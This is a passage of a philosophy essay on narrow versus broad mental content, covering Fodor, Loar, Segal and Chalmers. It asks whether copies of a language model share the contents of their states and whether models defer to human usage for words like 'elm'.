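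They also find "normally" ambiguous. If it means "usually", Fodor has shown only that Frege cases are unusual, which doesn't make them exceptions to a law. If it instead limits psychological laws to people who know all the relevant facts, those laws can't explain actions that fail through ignorance, and explaining such actions is a large part of psychology's purpose.

This leaves the simpler claim that Frege cases are rare and follow no pattern. Brook and Stainton complain that Fodor promised a mechanism like the police and never described one. People generally know when two of their ideas concern the same person, but Fodor doesn't show that this is more than luck. It is also hard to judge how rare the exceptions are, because many Frege cases result in somebody not doing something, which is easy to overlook. Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, give the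 example of Fred, who wants his neighbour, Samuel Clemens, to like him. Fred hears that Mark Twain is vain, but he doesn't write Clemens a flattering letter because he doesn't know that Clemens is Twain.

Almotahari and Gray nevertheless defend Fodor's conclusion. They consider the law that if x wants to be in y's favour and believes that y is vain, x will flatter y. Fred breaks this law because his belief and his desire are not "coordinated", meaning that nothing in how Fred represents the man directly marks him as the same person in both. They compare Fred to an albino raven. Because its genes are abnormal, the albino raven does not refute the law that ravens are black.

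They also argue that adding ways of thinking to the law would make it worse. Fred would have flattered his neighbour if he had thought of him as Clemens in both attitudes, or as Twain in both. The particular way of thinking is therefore irrelevant, just as being a penny is irrelevant to whether a piece of copper conducts electricity. This is a good reason to keep particular ways of thinking out of the law. It less clearly excludes a law that requires only that the two ways match, since Fred would satisfy that law in either case.

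Bilgrami doubts that the form of mental sentences can do what Fodor wants. In a puzzle of Kripke's, a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman, and doesn't realise they are the same person. He knows only one name for them, so Fodor would have to say that he has two mental symbols for that name. But we say so because he fails to draw certain inferences. Bilgrami concludes that the role of the symbols in his reasoning solves the puzzle, and that their form just reflects that role.

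### A limited retreat

Fodor gave up narrow content only tentatively. Aydede and Robbins quote him as saying that he would not argue that psychological laws are broad, only that the case against broad laws is unconvincing, so "maybe narrow content is superfluous". This does not make narrow content incoherent. Duplicates would still share a function from contexts to broad contents, but psychologists who never met any duplicates would not need to mention it.

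Fodor's case therefore depends on what thinkers and their surroundings are like. Similarly, a shopkeeper in a country with many skilled forgers and no police would need a better way to tell whether a banknote is real than by its appearance.

### Models that people copy

With language models, exact duplicates are an ordinary product. Whether they cause trouble for Fodor depends on what differs around them.

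Copies of a model normally come from a single training run, so any content their "water" states get from training is the same in every copy. A pair like the Earth and Twin Earth networks would exist only if two separate training runs ended in identical weights, which doesn't happen in practice. So for words learned in training, a computational state is reliably correlated with one broad content, and this would be true even if XYZ were possible.

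Copies differ much more often in the individuals around them, as with the mayors of Ardley and Benfold. If users in 500 towns sent the same prompt without the mayor's name, the same computational state would occur with 500 different broad contents. Someone who knew only the state would have a one in 500 chance of naming the right mayor, but could get it right every time if they also knew the user's town. Broad content is therefore reliably linked to the state and its context together, as in the mapping account.

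Not all such duplicates are accidents. Developers often test a model by sending it messages from invented customers, and a real customer could send the same text. The model's state would then be about a person in the real customer's run and about nobody in the test.

The copies' judgements can also be about different natural kinds, if a conversation introduces a word that is new to the model. Two hikers might each type "My family calls this green stone mossrock. Can I clean it with vinegar?" One has jadeite and the other has nephrite. If the copies' judgements are about whatever the hikers are holding, they are about different minerals. Both minerals exist, so the example doesn't depend on impossible chemistry.

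Aydede discusses bacteria that raise the same issue. In the northern hemisphere, their tiny internal magnets steer them down towards water without oxygen, which is safe for them. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would steer them up to the surface, where they would die. The magnets carry information about where the oxygen-free water is if we consider only northern seas, but only about magnetic north if we consider both hemispheres. Aydede accepts both descriptions, and suggests that the kind of content we get from the wider comparison may be better for psychological explanation. Similarly, if we consider only users in Ardley, the model's state carries information about Ardley's mayor, but across all 500 towns it carries information only about the user's mayor, whoever that is. The wider comparison seems the natural one for a system that runs in all these places.

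A psychology of models may still not need narrow content, because a broad law can use a variable, as the law about flattery does. For example, if a model has to welcome y and judges that y used to teach, it will probably mention teaching. This law covers all 500 copies, but it doesn't explain why they might write exactly the same words. To explain that, we have to mention something they share, which could simply be their activations, as Stich would point out.

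Fodor's treatment of experts fits only some deployments. A model with a search engine can look up what botanists say about a tree, while a copy that receives only typed text can consult nobody except its user. But botanists have already influenced that copy's weights through the training text. People write different things about elms and beeches, so a model is less likely than Fodor to represent the two alike.

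Frege cases are a separate problem, because they can arise within a single copy. Fodor's argument from the normal success of rational action gives us little reason to expect a network trained on text to connect names that refer to the same thing. Training provides something like his police, since a network that fails to connect "Twain" with "Clemens" will predict some passages badly, and training then adjusts its weights. But this helps only with connections that matter for predicting the text, and it ends when the developer freezes the weights. Brook and Stainton note that Fodor wanted a mechanism that keeps operating.

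Copying also makes a model's failures more systematic than Oedipus's single mistake of marrying his mother. If a prompt leads a model to treat one person as two, every copy will tend to make the same mistake whenever anyone sends that prompt. Before treating these failures as accidents, researchers would have to measure how many prompts cause them and check whether those prompts have something in common, such as rare names.

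## Loar and Segal: narrow content with truth conditions of its own

Fodor's narrow contents are neither true nor false until we supply a context. Brian Loar and Gabriel Segal each proposed a kind of narrow content that already represents things as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. Loar thought that beliefs have both this narrow content and broad content. Segal argues that concepts such as "water" have only narrow content.

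### What a belief report leaves out

Loar's *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988) concerns reports such as "Oscar believes that water is wet", and in particular the clause that begins with "that". It is natural to assume that if the same that-clause truly reports two beliefs, the believers conceive of things in the same way. Loar denied this. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, describes his example of Paul, who wrongly thinks that the word "cat" names two kinds of animal. When Paul says that he likes cats, his friends report that he likes cats, whichever kind he has in mind. He could also believe both that cats have tails and that cats don't, without being irrational, because he has two conceptions of cats. (Kripke's Pierre, who holds opposite opinions of London under two names, is a similar case.)

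Loar called what a that-clause reports "social content", since it depends on what the words mean in a community, and he called the way the thinker conceives things "psychological content". In another of his examples, someone finds a diary that says nobody swam that day because the water was too rough. The diary could have come from Earth or Twin Earth, so the reader doesn't know whether the writer was thinking about H2O or XYZ, but can still understand why nobody swam. The reader seems to have grasped the psychological content without the social content. But the reader also assumes that "swam" and "rough" mean what they do in English. If those meanings are broad too, the reader has ignored one fact about the diary's origin while relying on others.

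A critic could object that a thought's content must specify the conditions under which the thought is true, and that no that-clause does this for both Oscar and his double. Balog, in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, explains that Loar agreed about that-clauses but suggested, without fully endorsing it, that psychological content determines "realisation conditions". These are the centred worlds that are as the thinker personally conceives things to be. Burge's patient, for example, thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. If Burge is right, this is true only if the patient has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, which is impossible. But the realisation condition could easily be met, because it is that the person at the centre has the sort of ailment the patient has in mind, which can affect muscles as well as joints.

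Loar rejected the mapping account because he thought it could not distinguish the thought that gin is delicious from the thought that vodka is delicious. In any context, he argued, each thought is about whatever liquid is at the start of a certain kind of causal path to it, so both thoughts have the same mapping. Balog finds it unclear why Loar assumed that nothing more specific goes into the mapping. If the things a thinker associates with gin, such as juniper, helped to determine it, the two thoughts would have different mappings. Balog also thinks that Loar's own proposal is not far from a mapping.

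### Stalnaker and Jackson

In his 1990 reply to Loar, Stalnaker remarks that belief states are as "infected" by causes and other people as language is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes a dilemma to him. If psychological contents have only realisation conditions, we have to find them by starting with broad contents and extracting whatever is narrow. If they have actual truth conditions, they are broad. The first half is right about the diary, since its reader starts from an ordinary understanding of "water". But how we discover a content doesn't settle what determines it. Chemists discovered the shapes of molecules from the molecules' effects on instruments, but a molecule's shape is still intrinsic to it.

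Jackson answered Stalnaker in *Narrow Content and Representation* (2003). According to Balog, Jackson holds that descriptions can capture the internal side of a concept. The description for "water" would be roughly "the clear, odourless liquid around here". Oscar and his double associate the same description with the word, so they divide the possibilities the same way.

On Jackson's account, an internalist can accept much of what Stalnaker says. Oscar's surroundings and neighbours caused him to have the conception he has, but something can cause a state without being part of what it takes to be in that state. Heat from a kiln makes a pot hard, but a duplicate pot that had never been in a kiln would be just as hard. Stalnaker needs the stronger claim that a duplicate of Oscar whose conception had different causes would conceive of the world differently. Whether the duplicate would do so depends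 on whether the description itself is narrow.

### Descriptions that need further descriptions

On the simplest account, narrow content is such a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. This description picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, and unlike Fodor's function, it is easy to put into words.

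But those words may be broad too. "Liquid" has a technical meaning that might not match what people can observe, and Burge's argument applies to nearly any word that someone only partly understands. We could replace "lake" with "a large area of liquid surrounded by land", but then we would have to describe liquid and land. We can stop only at words whose content is already narrow. Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer made this objection to an early version of Fodor's theory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "wet" and "painful" might be open to new Twin Earth cases.

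Loar considered stopping at concepts of logic, sensation, cause, physical objects and space. He decided this would not work, because he thought concepts of space and physical objects work partly like "this" and "there", so what they refer to depends on the surroundings.

This is a serious objection to stating narrow contents in English but a weaker one to their existence, since someone might distinguish possibilities in a way that no English phrase captures. A defender who gives up on descriptions still has to find another source for the content.

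### Content from conscious experience

Loar eventually looked to conscious experience for the source of a concept's directedness. When someone sees a lemon, the experience seems to present an object with a certain colour and shape. Loar argued that the same experiences in a brain in a vat would also seem to present such an object, even if the brain had never been near a lemon. He called this internal side of perception "paint that points". On his view, the concept of a lemon gets its directedness from the experience of seeing lemons, and more theoretical concepts get theirs through their connections with perceptual ones.

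The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a related argument from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, known as the argument from phenomenal intentionality:

1. Some content depends only on what experience is like for the subject.
2. What experience is like depends only on narrow factors.
3. Therefore, some content is narrow.

Both premises are controversial. Some philosophers hold that surroundings help determine what an experience is like, and others deny that experience fixes any content by itself. Supporters find it plausible that the brain in the vat would share both a normal person's experience and much of what that experience represents. Even if they are right about perception, it doesn't follow that beliefs have narrow content, so Horgan and Tienson also argue that believing and wanting have distinctive experiences.

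Pitt thinks that Loar needed this bolder claim, because perception alone can't supply the content of non-perceptual concepts. Pitt also denies that a concept can have a perception as a part. Pitt mentions an acquaintance who was born without a sense of smell but could explain what smelling is as well as Pitt could. She didn't know what lavender smells like, but Pitt holds that this kind of knowledge isn't conceptual.

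Loar's account is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows whether the model has any experience. If it has none, it has no narrow content of this kind, however well it answers questions. It might still have broad content, because Loar thought that reference depends partly on causal relations to external things. If a model that receives only text has experience, it presumably lacks the perceptual kind on which Loar based his theory. Even a conscious model's weights might not determine what its experience is like. If experience depends on the hardware, two machines running the same weights on the same prompt could differ in experience, and therefore in narrow content.

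### Segal on things that do not exist

Segal argues without mentioning consciousness, and he starts by replacing the water example with a Twin Earth case that our laws of nature allow. Topaz and citrine are different compounds, but yellow samples of the two look alike to the naked eye. Suppose that one planet has only topaz, another has only citrine, and in 1750 people on both call their stones "topaz". Externalists usually hold that the two groups have different concepts, because having a concept of a natural kind requires contact with samples of it, directly or through other people.

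Segal objects that people have many concepts of kinds with no samples, such as witches and phlogiston. The Fang, who live mainly in Gabon and Cameroon, have a concept of ancestor ghosts called bekong. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer reported that when the Fang hear a story about one ghost's powers, they assume all or most ghosts have them, much as people generalise from one tiger to others. If we said "bekong" expressed no concept, we could not explain what the Fang do when they think a ghost has made someone ill.

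Segal next argues that kinds which do exist make no difference either. His example is ME, or chronic fatigue syndrome, which doctors disagreed about when he was writing. He imagines one planet where a single virus causes most cases, and another where the symptoms have so many unrelated causes that doctors eventually conclude there is no such illness. Two duplicates called Peter, one on each planet, hear from their doctors that they have ME, and both take time off work.

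The Peter on the planet without the illness must have some concept of ME, or we could not explain why he stays at home. He must get this concept from things like the state of his brain, his symptoms and his conversation with the doctor, since the virus can't be part of what gives it to him. The other Peter has all of these too, so he must have the same concept. At most, the virus gives his concept an additional, broad content.

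An externalist could answer that the absence of a virus matters, so the same brain state and conversation produce one concept where there is a virus and another where there is none. Segal finds this implausible, because developmental psychologists don't usually mention whether the concepts they study are empty. That is some evidence about what psychologists need, though they might have no reason to compare a planet that has the virus with one that doesn't.

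Segal also asks externalists what an empty concept would apply to. If they say it couldn't apply to anything, they have to deny that there could have been ghosts. If they say it would apply to anything sufficiently ghostly, they seem to abandon their usual view that hidden structure matters. Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, replies that externalism is a claim about natural kinds, so it doesn't settle what a concept applies to when there is no kind. If the stuff in the lakes all has one composition, "water" applies only to stuff with that composition. If there was never any water, "water" applies to anything with the right appearance. This seems a good answer. But duplicates could share all these conditionals, which is close to what an internalist wants, although Korman says we need not treat the conditionals as part of the concept.

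### One content or two?

Even without the virus, the content of a patient's concept could still depend on how doctors use the word, so Segal needs a separate argument against Burge. He imagines a man called Bert who reads a rheumatologist's article and gets the impression that "arthritis" covers aching muscles. Years later, Bert reads a bad photocopy of the same article, misreads "arthritis" as "anthnitis", and learns correctly that it means inflammation of the joints. He now insists that anthnitis isn't arthritis, so he has two concepts. The rheumatologist has only one, and Bert defers to her in using both words. If deferring were enough to give him her concept, both words would express that same concept.

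But someone like Burge's patient would accept correction and say that he had been wrong about arthritis. Segal answers that a concept can survive a change in what it applies to, as a child's concept of belief seems to do. Ordinary reports of what people believe may not settle which concepts they have either. In Pitt's example, Marge says that you can judge a diamond by how many "faucets" it has. People might naturally report that she believes this, but she was surely thinking of facets.

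If Segal is right about concepts of kinds, Oscar and his double share a concept that applies to both H2O and XYZ, and Oscar would be right to call XYZ "water". But a jeweller who discovers that a stone labelled "topaz" is citrine will normally say that the label was wrong all along, whereas Segal has to say that it may have been right for whoever wrote it. Segal makes an exception for thoughts about "this ring", which concern different rings for different people, but he doubts that this difference is psychological.

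Segal calls the attempt to combine narrow and broad contents an "unworkable compromise". One way to combine them is to start with ordinary reports of what someone thinks and remove whatever the person's duplicates don't share. This works for Oscar, but ordinary reports attribute the doctor's concept to the arthritis patient, and removing part of that concept won't show how the patient's own concept differs.

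Pitt also objects that Loar's account can give a single belief two contents that can't both be true of the same animal. Suppose Paul thinks the "cat" in his neighbour's garden is really a furry-looking salamander. His aunt hears him mention it and reports that he believes there is a cat in the garden. On Loar's account, Paul's belief then has both the content that a mammal is there and the content that an amphibian is there. Loar could reply that the contents have different uses. Other people can learn from the aunt's report what is in the garden, while Paul's conception of the animal helps to predict that he will look for it in the pond.

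### Phlogiston and water in a language model

Suppose engineers train a network only on text written before 1770, when many chemists believed in phlogiston and nobody knew the composition of water. Someone asks it why a candle in a dish of water goes out when covered with a jar. The network's answer is that the air in the jar can't absorb any more phlogiston. Suppose also that its activations include this judgement and the judgement that there is water in the dish.

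On a second planet, people wrote exactly the same text, and engineers there trained a network with the same weights. But the liquid in the dish is XYZ, and burning things really do give off a substance that the locals call "phlogiston". (Our laws of nature probably rule this planet out, but the example shows where the accounts differ.)

On Segal's account, the two networks share both concepts. Their judgement about phlogiston is false on Earth and true on the other planet, while their judgement about water is true on both. If engineers moved the Earth network to the other planet, its judgement about water would still be true on Segal's account but false on Putnam's.

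Loar's 1988 account gives similar results if we can say how the network conceives of water and phlogiston. Its answers might support describing phlogiston as "a substance that burning things give off and air absorbs". But we would then need to describe how it conceives of burning and air, which starts a regress. A person might stop the regress at the look of a flame, but a network that only receives text would reach more words. We could try "whatever these writers call 'air'", but the content of that description depends on the writers, so it is broad.

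A modern model complicates the comparison because it is trained on text in which people explain that phlogiston doesn't exist and that water is H2O. Segal could allow that the model's concept of water excludes XYZ. But chemists on Twin Earth would have written a different formula, so a network trained on their work would normally have different weights and would not be a duplicate of the model trained on Earth.

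Do the weights alone suffice for these contents? The phlogiston case gives good reason to think that the substance itself isn't needed. The concept may still depend on the chemists who wrote about phlogiston, since the network could have borrowed it from them. But if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, without any influence from the chemists, the network would give the same answers, and we could predict them equally well by assuming that it had a concept of phlogiston.

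Segal considers a similar case, in which people appear by accident in a desert on a planet that has never had water. They say there is water beyond the dunes and start walking. He thinks they have a concept of water because this would explain where they go, but admits that this claim is harder to defend for people who never learned anything.

The case for attributing concepts is harder still to make for the network. Segal argues that we have to attribute concepts to the Fang because neither neurology nor a theory of uninterpreted symbols comes close to explaining what they do. For the network, engineers have the weights and the code, and can calculate each answer without mentioning phlogiston. If the network's states have content, Segal's argument is a good reason to think that the content doesn't depend on which substances exist. But we need a separate argument that they have content at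 all, such as the one that a list of calculations would miss some generalisations.

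## Chalmers' epistemic two-dimensional semantics

Loar could not find enough words with narrow meanings to describe how Oscar conceives of water. Chalmers starts from how a thinker ought to reason, and thinks that narrow content doesn't require such a description. Suppose Oscar learned that every chemist had been mistaken and that the liquid in Earth's lakes and taps has always been XYZ. He ought to conclude that water is XYZ. If his double learned that the liquid around him had always been H2O, he ought to conclude, as he would put it, that "water is H2O". Given any one supposition about their surroundings, the two men ought to reach matching conclusions. For Chalmers, this pattern of conclusions is the narrow content of their thoughts.

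### Epistemic possibility and scenarios

A thought is a priori if reasoning alone could justify it conclusively. Chalmers calls such a thought epistemically necessary. A thought is epistemically possible if nobody could rule it out a priori. "Water is XYZ" is false, but it is epistemically possible because reasoning alone could not refute it. "Seven is an even number" is not epistemically possible.

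A scenario is a way the actual world might be, complete in every detail, that nobody could rule out a priori. The thought that water is XYZ is too incomplete to be a scenario, since it leaves open nearly everything else, such as how many lakes there are. A thinker with no experience cannot rule out any scenario, and each belief the thinker acquires excludes some of them.

Chalmers usually represents a scenario by a centred world, which is a world with a marked individual and time. These mark the thinker's position, which a complete description of the world may leave open. If Earth and Twin Earth were in the same universe, Oscar could know the complete description and still not know whether water is H2O or XYZ, because he wouldn't know which planet he was on.

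Centred worlds might not cover every scenario. Suppose a god exists in every possible world, but nobody can prove this by reasoning alone. A godless scenario would then be open a priori, but no centred world would match it. Chalmers doubts that there are truths like this, but he chooses his terms to allow for them. He calls a function defined over centred possible worlds a "primary intension" and one defined over scenarios an "epistemic intension", though the difference doesn't matter for water.

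### Actual and counterfactual

We can consider the XYZ world, in which the lakes hold XYZ, in two ways. To consider it as actual is to suppose that our own world is like that. We then naturally conclude that if the liquid in the lakes is XYZ, water is XYZ. To consider it as counterfactual is to accept that our lakes hold H2O and ask what would have been true if they had held XYZ. According to Kripke and Putnam, water would still have been H2O, and the lakes would have held something else.

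A more exact definition needs what Chalmers calls a canonical description, D, which describes a scenario completely. Apart from words such as "I" and "now", which locate the centre, D may contain only semantically neutral terms, roughly those that can't change their extension between Earth and Twin Earth. (Critics doubt that there are enough of these.) If the sentence S expresses a thought, a scenario verifies the thought when the following is a priori:

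if D, then S.

The scenario falsifies the thought when "if D, then not S" is a priori. Chalmers uses the XYZ world to explain why D's vocabulary is restricted. On Kripke's theory, "water is H2O" is true of that world considered as counterfactual. If D could include this sentence, the scenario would trivially and wrongly verify that water is H2O.

A thought's epistemic intension is the function that yields "true" for each scenario that verifies the thought and "false" for each that falsifies it. For instance, the intension of Chalmers' thought "I am a philosopher" is true in every scenario with a philosopher at the centre. One of these has Immanuel Kant at the centre, since Chalmers can't rule out a priori that he is Kant. The intension of a provable truth of arithmetic is true in every scenario.

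These definitions assume scrutability, the thesis that a suitable basic description of the world would let an ideal reasoner work out all other truths. Whether a limited reasoner has such intensions is a further question. *That May Be Jupiter* (Brogaard 2007) reports some evidence for scrutability that David Chalmers and Frank Jackson drew from the concept of knowledge. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of knowledge, but people can usually tell whether somebody in a story has it. If a man reads the right time from a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier, most people judge, without needing further facts, that he doesn't know the time. So a person can have a stable pattern of judgements without a definition that would generate them. This is why Chalmers insists that an epistemic intension is a function and not a description. "The clear, drinkable liquid around here" gives a rough idea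 of the intension of "water", but if "liquid" turns out to have a broad meaning, that is a flaw in our summary.

### One thought, two dimensions

A two-dimensional intension combines both ways of considering a world. For a thought such as "water is H2O", let

t(V, W) = the thought's truth value in W considered as counterfactual, if V is actual.

| | H2O world as counterfactual | XYZ world as counterfactual |
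|---|---|---|
| H2O world as actual | **true** | true |
| XYZ world as actual | false | **false** |

In the first row we suppose, correctly, that the lakes hold H2O. Water is then H2O, and would still have been H2O if the lakes had held XYZ. In the second row we suppose that the lakes hold XYZ. Water is then XYZ, and would have been XYZ whatever the lakes had held, so "water is H2O" is false throughout the row.

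If A is the actual scenario, the subjunctive intension is t(A, W), the first row. It is true in both worlds and, on Kripke's theory, in every other world too, so the thought is necessary in this dimension. The epistemic intension is t(V, V), shown in bold. It is true in one scenario and false in the other, so the thought is contingent in this dimension. This explains how chemists could have needed experiments to discover a necessary truth.

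The opposite combination also occurs. The philosopher Gareth Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. We can know a priori that if anyone invented the zip, Julius did, and this thought's epistemic intension is true in every scenario. But somebody else might have invented the zip, so its subjunctive intension is false in some worlds.

Only the epistemic intension is meant to be narrow, and Chalmers agrees with externalists about the subjunctive intension. The subjunctive intension of Oscar's concept of water picks out H2O in every world, while that of his double's concept picks out XYZ.

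### The thought need not be in the scenario

The bold entries look like a diagonal proposition, and epistemic intensions and diagonal propositions often have the same values, but Chalmers defines epistemic intensions without reference to what anyone in the scenario thinks or says. The epistemic intension of "There are no utterances" is therefore true in a scenario without utterances, where the sentence's diagonal proposition has no value.

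This also removes Block and Stalnaker's question about what has to stay the same when we look for a thought in another context. We take the thought Oscar has on Earth and ask what would follow from it together with a hypothesis about the world, so we don't have to decide what would count as the same thought on Twin Earth.

Another problem with the mapping account was that every small change inside a thinker might produce a new narrow content. According to Chalmers, learning something new usually changes which scenarios we think are likely to be actual, but not what we ought to conclude if a given scenario is actual. Thinkers who are very different inside can therefore share an epistemic intension, as two strangers do when each thinks "I am hungry". Similarly, an extra comma in the Ardley prompt would change a model's activations slightly, but presumably not which suppositions would make its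 judgement about the mayor true.

Chalmers also thinks he has answered Fodor's worry that narrow content is neither true nor false. Fodor's function yields a broad content, which we then have to evaluate, whereas an epistemic intension yields a truth value directly. The intension still needs a centre, since "I am hungry" may be true of one person and false of another. But ordinary content also needs a world to have a truth value, and a thinker's place in their own world supplies the centre.

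### Why duplicates share epistemic intensions

Chalmers' argument that epistemic content is narrow has two premises:

1. If a thought is a priori for one thinker, the corresponding thought is a priori for every duplicate.
2. When one thinker entertains the hypothesis that a scenario is actual, every duplicate who has the corresponding thought entertains the same hypothesis.

Suppose that D describes a scenario and that Oscar could justify a priori the thought "if D, then there is water in my pool". The first premise implies that his double could justify the corresponding thought a priori, and the second implies that D describes the same scenario for both men. So any scenario that verifies Oscar's thought about his pool also verifies his double's.

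The second premise depends on D's neutral vocabulary. If D contained the word "water", Oscar would be supposing something about H2O and his double would be supposing something about XYZ. The first premise is plausible because the two men could go through the same steps of reasoning without consulting their surroundings. But it assumes that the surroundings don't help determine whether those steps justify the conclusion. An externalist who thinks that reasoning justifies a belief only if the thinker has the right kind of history would reject it. The argument also doesn't show that any particular system has epistemic intensions. If a network has them, its duplicates have the same ones, but the weights of a network that can't reason a priori may not determine any.

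Chalmers later qualified the claim about duplicates in response to an example from Justin Fisher. Fisher imagines a species whose brains evolved to rely on a pulse of cosmic rays every hundredth of a second, and another species whose brains work only without the pulses. A member of each could briefly have exactly the same brain state while one drove a car and the other played the saxophone. Chalmers concedes that their thoughts would differ, and says duplicates must also share their dispositions to move from one internal state to the next. An exact duplicate of a network already meets this requirement, because it runs the same code.

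### Oscar, a brain in a vat and the arthritis patient

Oscar and his double each think "There is water in my pool". They ought to agree about whether the thought is true in any given scenario. It is true if the lakes and the pool all hold H2O, and also if they all hold XYZ. In a third scenario, the lakes hold XYZ but the pool holds H2O, and both men should conclude that there is no water in the pool.

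Chalmers extends this to Vat Oscar, a brain in a vat that receives artificial stimulation and matches Oscar's brain. Vat Oscar has never been near a lake, but he can suppose that he lives among lakes of XYZ and draw the conclusions Oscar would draw. Putnam had argued that a brain in a vat couldn't think that it was one. Chalmers replies that it could have a thought with the appropriate epistemic content, even if the subjunctive content was different. Like Vat Oscar, a model that receives only text has had no contact with lakes, but nobody has shown that it can reason about them as Oscar can.

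In the arthritis case, Burge's patient has a deferential concept, meaning that he leaves its extension to his community's usage. Suppose that he and his double each think "Arthritis sometimes occurs in the thigh". Either man should give up the thought if he accepts that the people around him use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints, and keep it if he accepts that they also use it for a disease of the muscles. So the two men share an epistemic intension, which picks out roughly whatever the people around the centre call "arthritis". The patient's thought is false and his double's is true because their communities use the word differently.

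This is a better account of the patient than the suggestion that he had a private concept of tharthritis. It explains why he withdrew his belief as soon as the doctor corrected him, and it still gives him a content that his double shares. Stalnaker asked what the thought's truth value would be in a world where nobody uses the word. Chalmers answers that it would have none, just as a thought about the present king of France may have none if there is no king. The thought would be true or false only in scenarios where the word is in use.

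### Does a model defer about elms?

Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. On Chalmers' account, the epistemic intension of Putnam's concept of an elm picks out roughly whatever people around him call "elm", and that of his concept of a beech picks out roughly whatever they call "beech". The two intensions differ even if Putnam knows nothing that distinguishes the trees.

Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, separates this kind of deference from the kind that applies to water. Nearly everyone can tell water from gin and olive oil, and needs a chemist only to determine its hidden nature. Someone who knows only that elms are deciduous trees needs help to apply the word even to an ordinary elm. Recanati adds that deference comes in degrees. Most people fall somewhere between a botanist and someone just repeating an unfamiliar word.

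A language model may seem to be at the far end of this range for almost every word, since it learned them all from other people's text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that an ordinary speaker's "beech" refers to beeches partly because of the word's history and partly because speakers defer to experts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports Patrick Butlin's view that models defer simply by adjusting their use of words to fit the human usage in their training data. This is a weaker condition than the intention to defer that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* requires.

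Butlin's view is a problem for anyone who wants the model's epistemic intensions to be narrow. If a random number generator produced the same weights, the resulting network would never have modified its use of words to fit anyone else's. On Butlin's view, its concepts would not be deferential, even though those of the trained model, its duplicate, would be. Chalmers holds that a thinker's functional organisation and conscious experience determine whether a use is deferential. The weights could determine this only if deference were a disposition of the finished network.

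The patient's reaction to his doctor suggests a test for deference in models. Suppose a model calls a tree an elm, and a user replies that botanists don't use the word for trees of that kind. If the model withdraws its claim, this is some evidence that it defers to competent speakers about the word's extension. The evidence is weak if the model would also give way to a user who insisted that "elm" means a kind of teapot, because it may simply agree with everyone.

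A deferential model would also need to settle whose usage counts. In Britain "sycamore" usually names a kind of maple, while in North America it usually names a plane tree. In "whatever people around here call 'sycamore'", the "people around here" could be the user's community or the writers of the training text. Brogaard considers a speaker who has heard of Richard Feynman but can say only that he was "a physicist or something". To find Feynman in a scenario, the speaker would look for the counterparts of the people she got the name from. By analogy, a model would defer to the writers of its training text, unless the prompt showed that the user's word came from somewhere else.

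### How much meaning does deference leave?

Suppose nearly all of a model's concepts are deferential. Its judgement that elms are trees is then true in every scenario in which the things people call "elms" are among the things they call "trees", including one in which people use "elm" for salmon and "tree" for fish. The judgement therefore contains almost no information about plants. Its epistemic intension is very similar to Stalnaker's diagonal proposition, which is that a certain sentence expresses a truth.

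The model's other judgements exclude fewer scenarios than we might expect. If the model also judges that elms have roots, that judgement excludes the salmon scenario, unless people there use "roots" for something that salmon have. Further judgements exclude more scenarios, but they also add words that people could have used for other things, as in Putnam's problem of reinterpretation.

If a model's concept of an elm is purely deferential, the information it has about elms is also not part of that concept. The model may be able to describe an elm's lopsided leaves and papery seeds, and explain how Dutch elm disease spreads, but it would be drawing on further beliefs about whatever people call "elm". A network that had seen the word only once in training, in a list of trees, could have a concept with the same epistemic intension. The shared intension would not explain why the first network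 gives good advice about a diseased elm and the second can't.

Deference can't be universal. The intension of "elm" relies on the idea of people using a word for something. If the model's concept of using a word were also deferential, it would pick out whatever people call "using a word", and we would need to know what calling is to find out what that is. A thinker who deferred about "if" and "not" also couldn't draw any conclusion from a description of a scenario.

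Chalmers denies that every utterance is deferential. He thinks Putnam's arguments don't extend to core uses of words such as "and", "two", "cause" and "friend". A nondeferential use of "and" is the easiest of these to attribute to a model, since a model could treat "A and B" as implying A without deferring to anyone else's usage. "Friend" is harder, because the model may know friendship only from what people have written about it. Chalmers adds that if everyone did defer about everything, the internal features of a whole community might still determine meaning, but those of a single speaker would not. In that case, a model's weights would determine whose usage it follows, and the rest of the meaning would depend on how those people use the word.

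A community can't supply a word's extension if all its members are deferring. Recanati argues that a chain of deference has to end with somebody who uses the word without relying on others. People who can recognise elms meet this condition for "elm", and a model trained on their writing may benefit from that. But suppose several models use a new word, "velm", and each defers to the others for its extension. They could all share the intension "whatever is called 'velm' around here", but it would pick out nothing.

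Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether the attitudes of a pure language model are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks that models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the language they use. Inheritance could give a model's "elm" the right extension, but it wouldn't make the epistemic intension any richer. For that, the model would need a way of identifying elms that doesn't depend on the word. Suppose we describe a scenario in which people call the trees with lopsided leaves and papery seeds "beeches", and the smooth-barked trees with triangular nuts "elms". A purely deferential thinker should conclude that elms have smooth bark, while a thinker with an independent concept should conclude that people there use the two names the other way round. If a model consistently reached the second conclusion, its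 concept of an elm would contain more than deference to other people's usage, at least to the extent that its concepts of bark, leaves and seeds weren't deferential too.

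## Ideal reflection and systems that cannot reflect ideally

Chalmers defines epistemic intensions by what ideal reasoning would conclude, but no person or network reasons ideally. We could test how a model responds to a scenario in which people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms, but its response might not match the ideal conclusion. A complete description of a scenario would be too long for anyone to read. If a theorem can be proved, its intension is true in every scenario, even if the proof is too hard for anyone to find. We have a rough idea of what it would mean for a person to think for longer and make no mistakes. It is less clear what this would mean for a network, or whether its weights would determine the result.

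### The facts an ideal reasoner starts from

Epistemic intensions rely on the scrutability thesis. Donaldson (2014), in *Constructing the World*, a review of Chalmers' 2012 book of that name, puts it roughly as follows. There is a small set of truths, with conjunction D, such that for every truth S it is a priori that

if D, then S.

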